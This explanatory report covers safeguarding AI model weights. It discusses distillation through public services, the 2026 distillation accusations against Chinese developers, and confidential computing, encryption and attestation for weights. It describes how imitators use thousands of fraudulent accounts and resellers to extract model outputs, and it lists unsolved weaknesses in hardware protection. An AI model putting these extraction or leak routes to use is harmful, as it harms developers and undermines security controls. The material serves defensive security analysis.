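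A developer can imitate a strong model without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

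The report adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and Brown and colleagues write that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals. Distillation through a public service is therefore less harmful than stealing the weights, but much harder to prevent.

A bandwidth cap does little to stop an imitator, because the imitator receives the same kind of data as an honest customer. If an imitator collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 17 bits per token, the total is 34 gigabytes, which would take about three days to send at 1 megabit per second.

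### The 2026 accusations

Collecting 16 million exchanges with a model is realistic. The US developer Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese AI companies held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. A limit on each account would not stop such a campaign, so the developer would have to recognise that many accounts belong together.

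In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing US technology through large-scale distillation. The accusation concerned Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The day before, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original design work (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

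*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee replied by joking that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Outside experts objected that the officials had not justified the claim of IP theft and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable 5, because a developer can add another model's answers in the last weeks of training. July 1 was also a re-release, as Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June.

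The accusations widened in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from US models, often through resellers that hid who was sending the queries, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

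The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that period, and R1 itself appeared in early 2025. This does not disprove the wider claim, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment on the advisory but reported no reply from either. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the US complaints an attack on China's AI industry. In July, China's commerce ministry had said that many US companies distil Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

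People familiar with the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. NDTV notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

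Whoever is right about Moonshot, such copying is possible, so a developer that keeps its weights perfectly secret can still lose some of their value through its own service. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns across accounts and companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators. The second measure can compromise integrity, because a customer the developer wrongly suspects would unknowingly receive worse answers.

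### Exposure in use

A key is small enough to stay in one protected place for as long as it exists. Thiergart and colleagues call for each accelerator in a weight enclave to have a dedicated secure element, a small protected area that stores keys and is inaccessible to the host computer. Programs can use a key through the secure element without reading it.

The example developer's weights take up as much space as 31 billion such keys. One copy would need at least 13 accelerators, even if each had 80 gigabytes of memory, and a popular service runs many copies at once. The accelerators also need the weights unencrypted, because they normally cannot calculate with encrypted numbers.

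Computing on encrypted data is possible, but it is 100 to 10,000 times slower, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026). An answer that now takes 10 seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

*Confidential computing* is a faster alternative. The processor runs a program in a trusted execution environment that even the operating system and the cloud company's management software cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets the weights' owner check which program is running before sending it anything secret.

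Older versions of this protection covered only the main processor, which was not enough for AI because the weights are in the accelerators most of the time. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the accelerator's memory and calculations. A developer that rents machines can therefore prevent the cloud company's staff from reading its weights directly from memory.

Several weaknesses remain:

- **Physical attacks.** Thiergart and colleagues note that suppliers of commercial accelerators do not claim to resist someone who attacks the chip itself. The weights must be readable inside the chip, so the draft asks for protection against tampering there too.
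- **Dependence on the main processor.** On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which followed the H100, memory isolation and code checks still rely on a protected environment in the main processor. A flaw there could expose the accelerator.
- **Harmless steps in a harmful order.** An attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data, and current products have no way to prevent this.
- **Indirect leaks.** Forough and colleagues list leaks through timing and similar signals as an unsolved problem for language models, along with the loss of speed on large ones.
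- **Gaps between parts.** Protection for one component does not automatically cover the connections to others, such as the link between the main processor and the accelerator.

Confidential computing also does not reveal a backdoor already in the weights. It does not stop distillation either, because the answers still have to leave the protected environment.

### What encrypting stored weights achieves

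Encryption can give weights some of the advantages of a key, but only while nobody is using them. Suppose the developer stores its closed weights *W* as a file encrypted with the key *K*:

*F* = Enc(*K*, *W*)

A thief who copies the encrypted weight file *F* without the key *K* cannot read the weights. The developer therefore has to keep only the 32-byte key secret, not the terabyte file, and the key fits in a secure element. Once a server decrypts the weights to load the model, protecting the key is no longer enough.

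| Stage | Where the weights are readable | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Nowhere | *F* and *K* |
| On the way to the server | Nowhere | *F* and *K* |
| Loaded and answering questions | In the accelerators' memory | Access to that memory |
| After shutdown, once the memory is clear | Nowhere | *F* and *K* |

In the third row, the thief no longer needs the key because the weights are already readable. They would stay readable even if the developer erased every copy of *K*. A commercial model may answer questions continuously for months, so its weights are in this state for most of the time they are in use.

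Encryption also removes the protection that the weights' size gave. Suppose a thief spent many weeks last year copying the encrypted file, *F*, from a poorly guarded backup. The thief now needs only the key, *K*, which could leave the developer's network in a quarter of a millisecond. The developer should therefore limit access to the encrypted file too, even though it is unreadable without *K*.

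Keeping *K* in a secure element stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder might still ask the hardware to decrypt the weights. The developer can make this harder by combining encryption with attestation:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and reports which program it is running.
2. The key store compares the report with a list of approved programs, and releases *K* only if they match.
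3. The accelerator receives *K* over an encrypted connection and decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory.
4. The accelerator returns answers but has no approved way to send out the weights.

This keeps readable weights away from the host computer, leaving only the accelerator and the approved program to attack. An insider who can get a malicious program approved could still defeat this protection, so the list of approved programs needs integrity protection even if anyone may read it.

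A developer can disable every encrypted copy of the weights, including old backups and stolen copies, by destroying all copies of the key *K*. This lets the developer retire a model without finding and wiping every disk, but it does not work on copies that someone has already decrypted.
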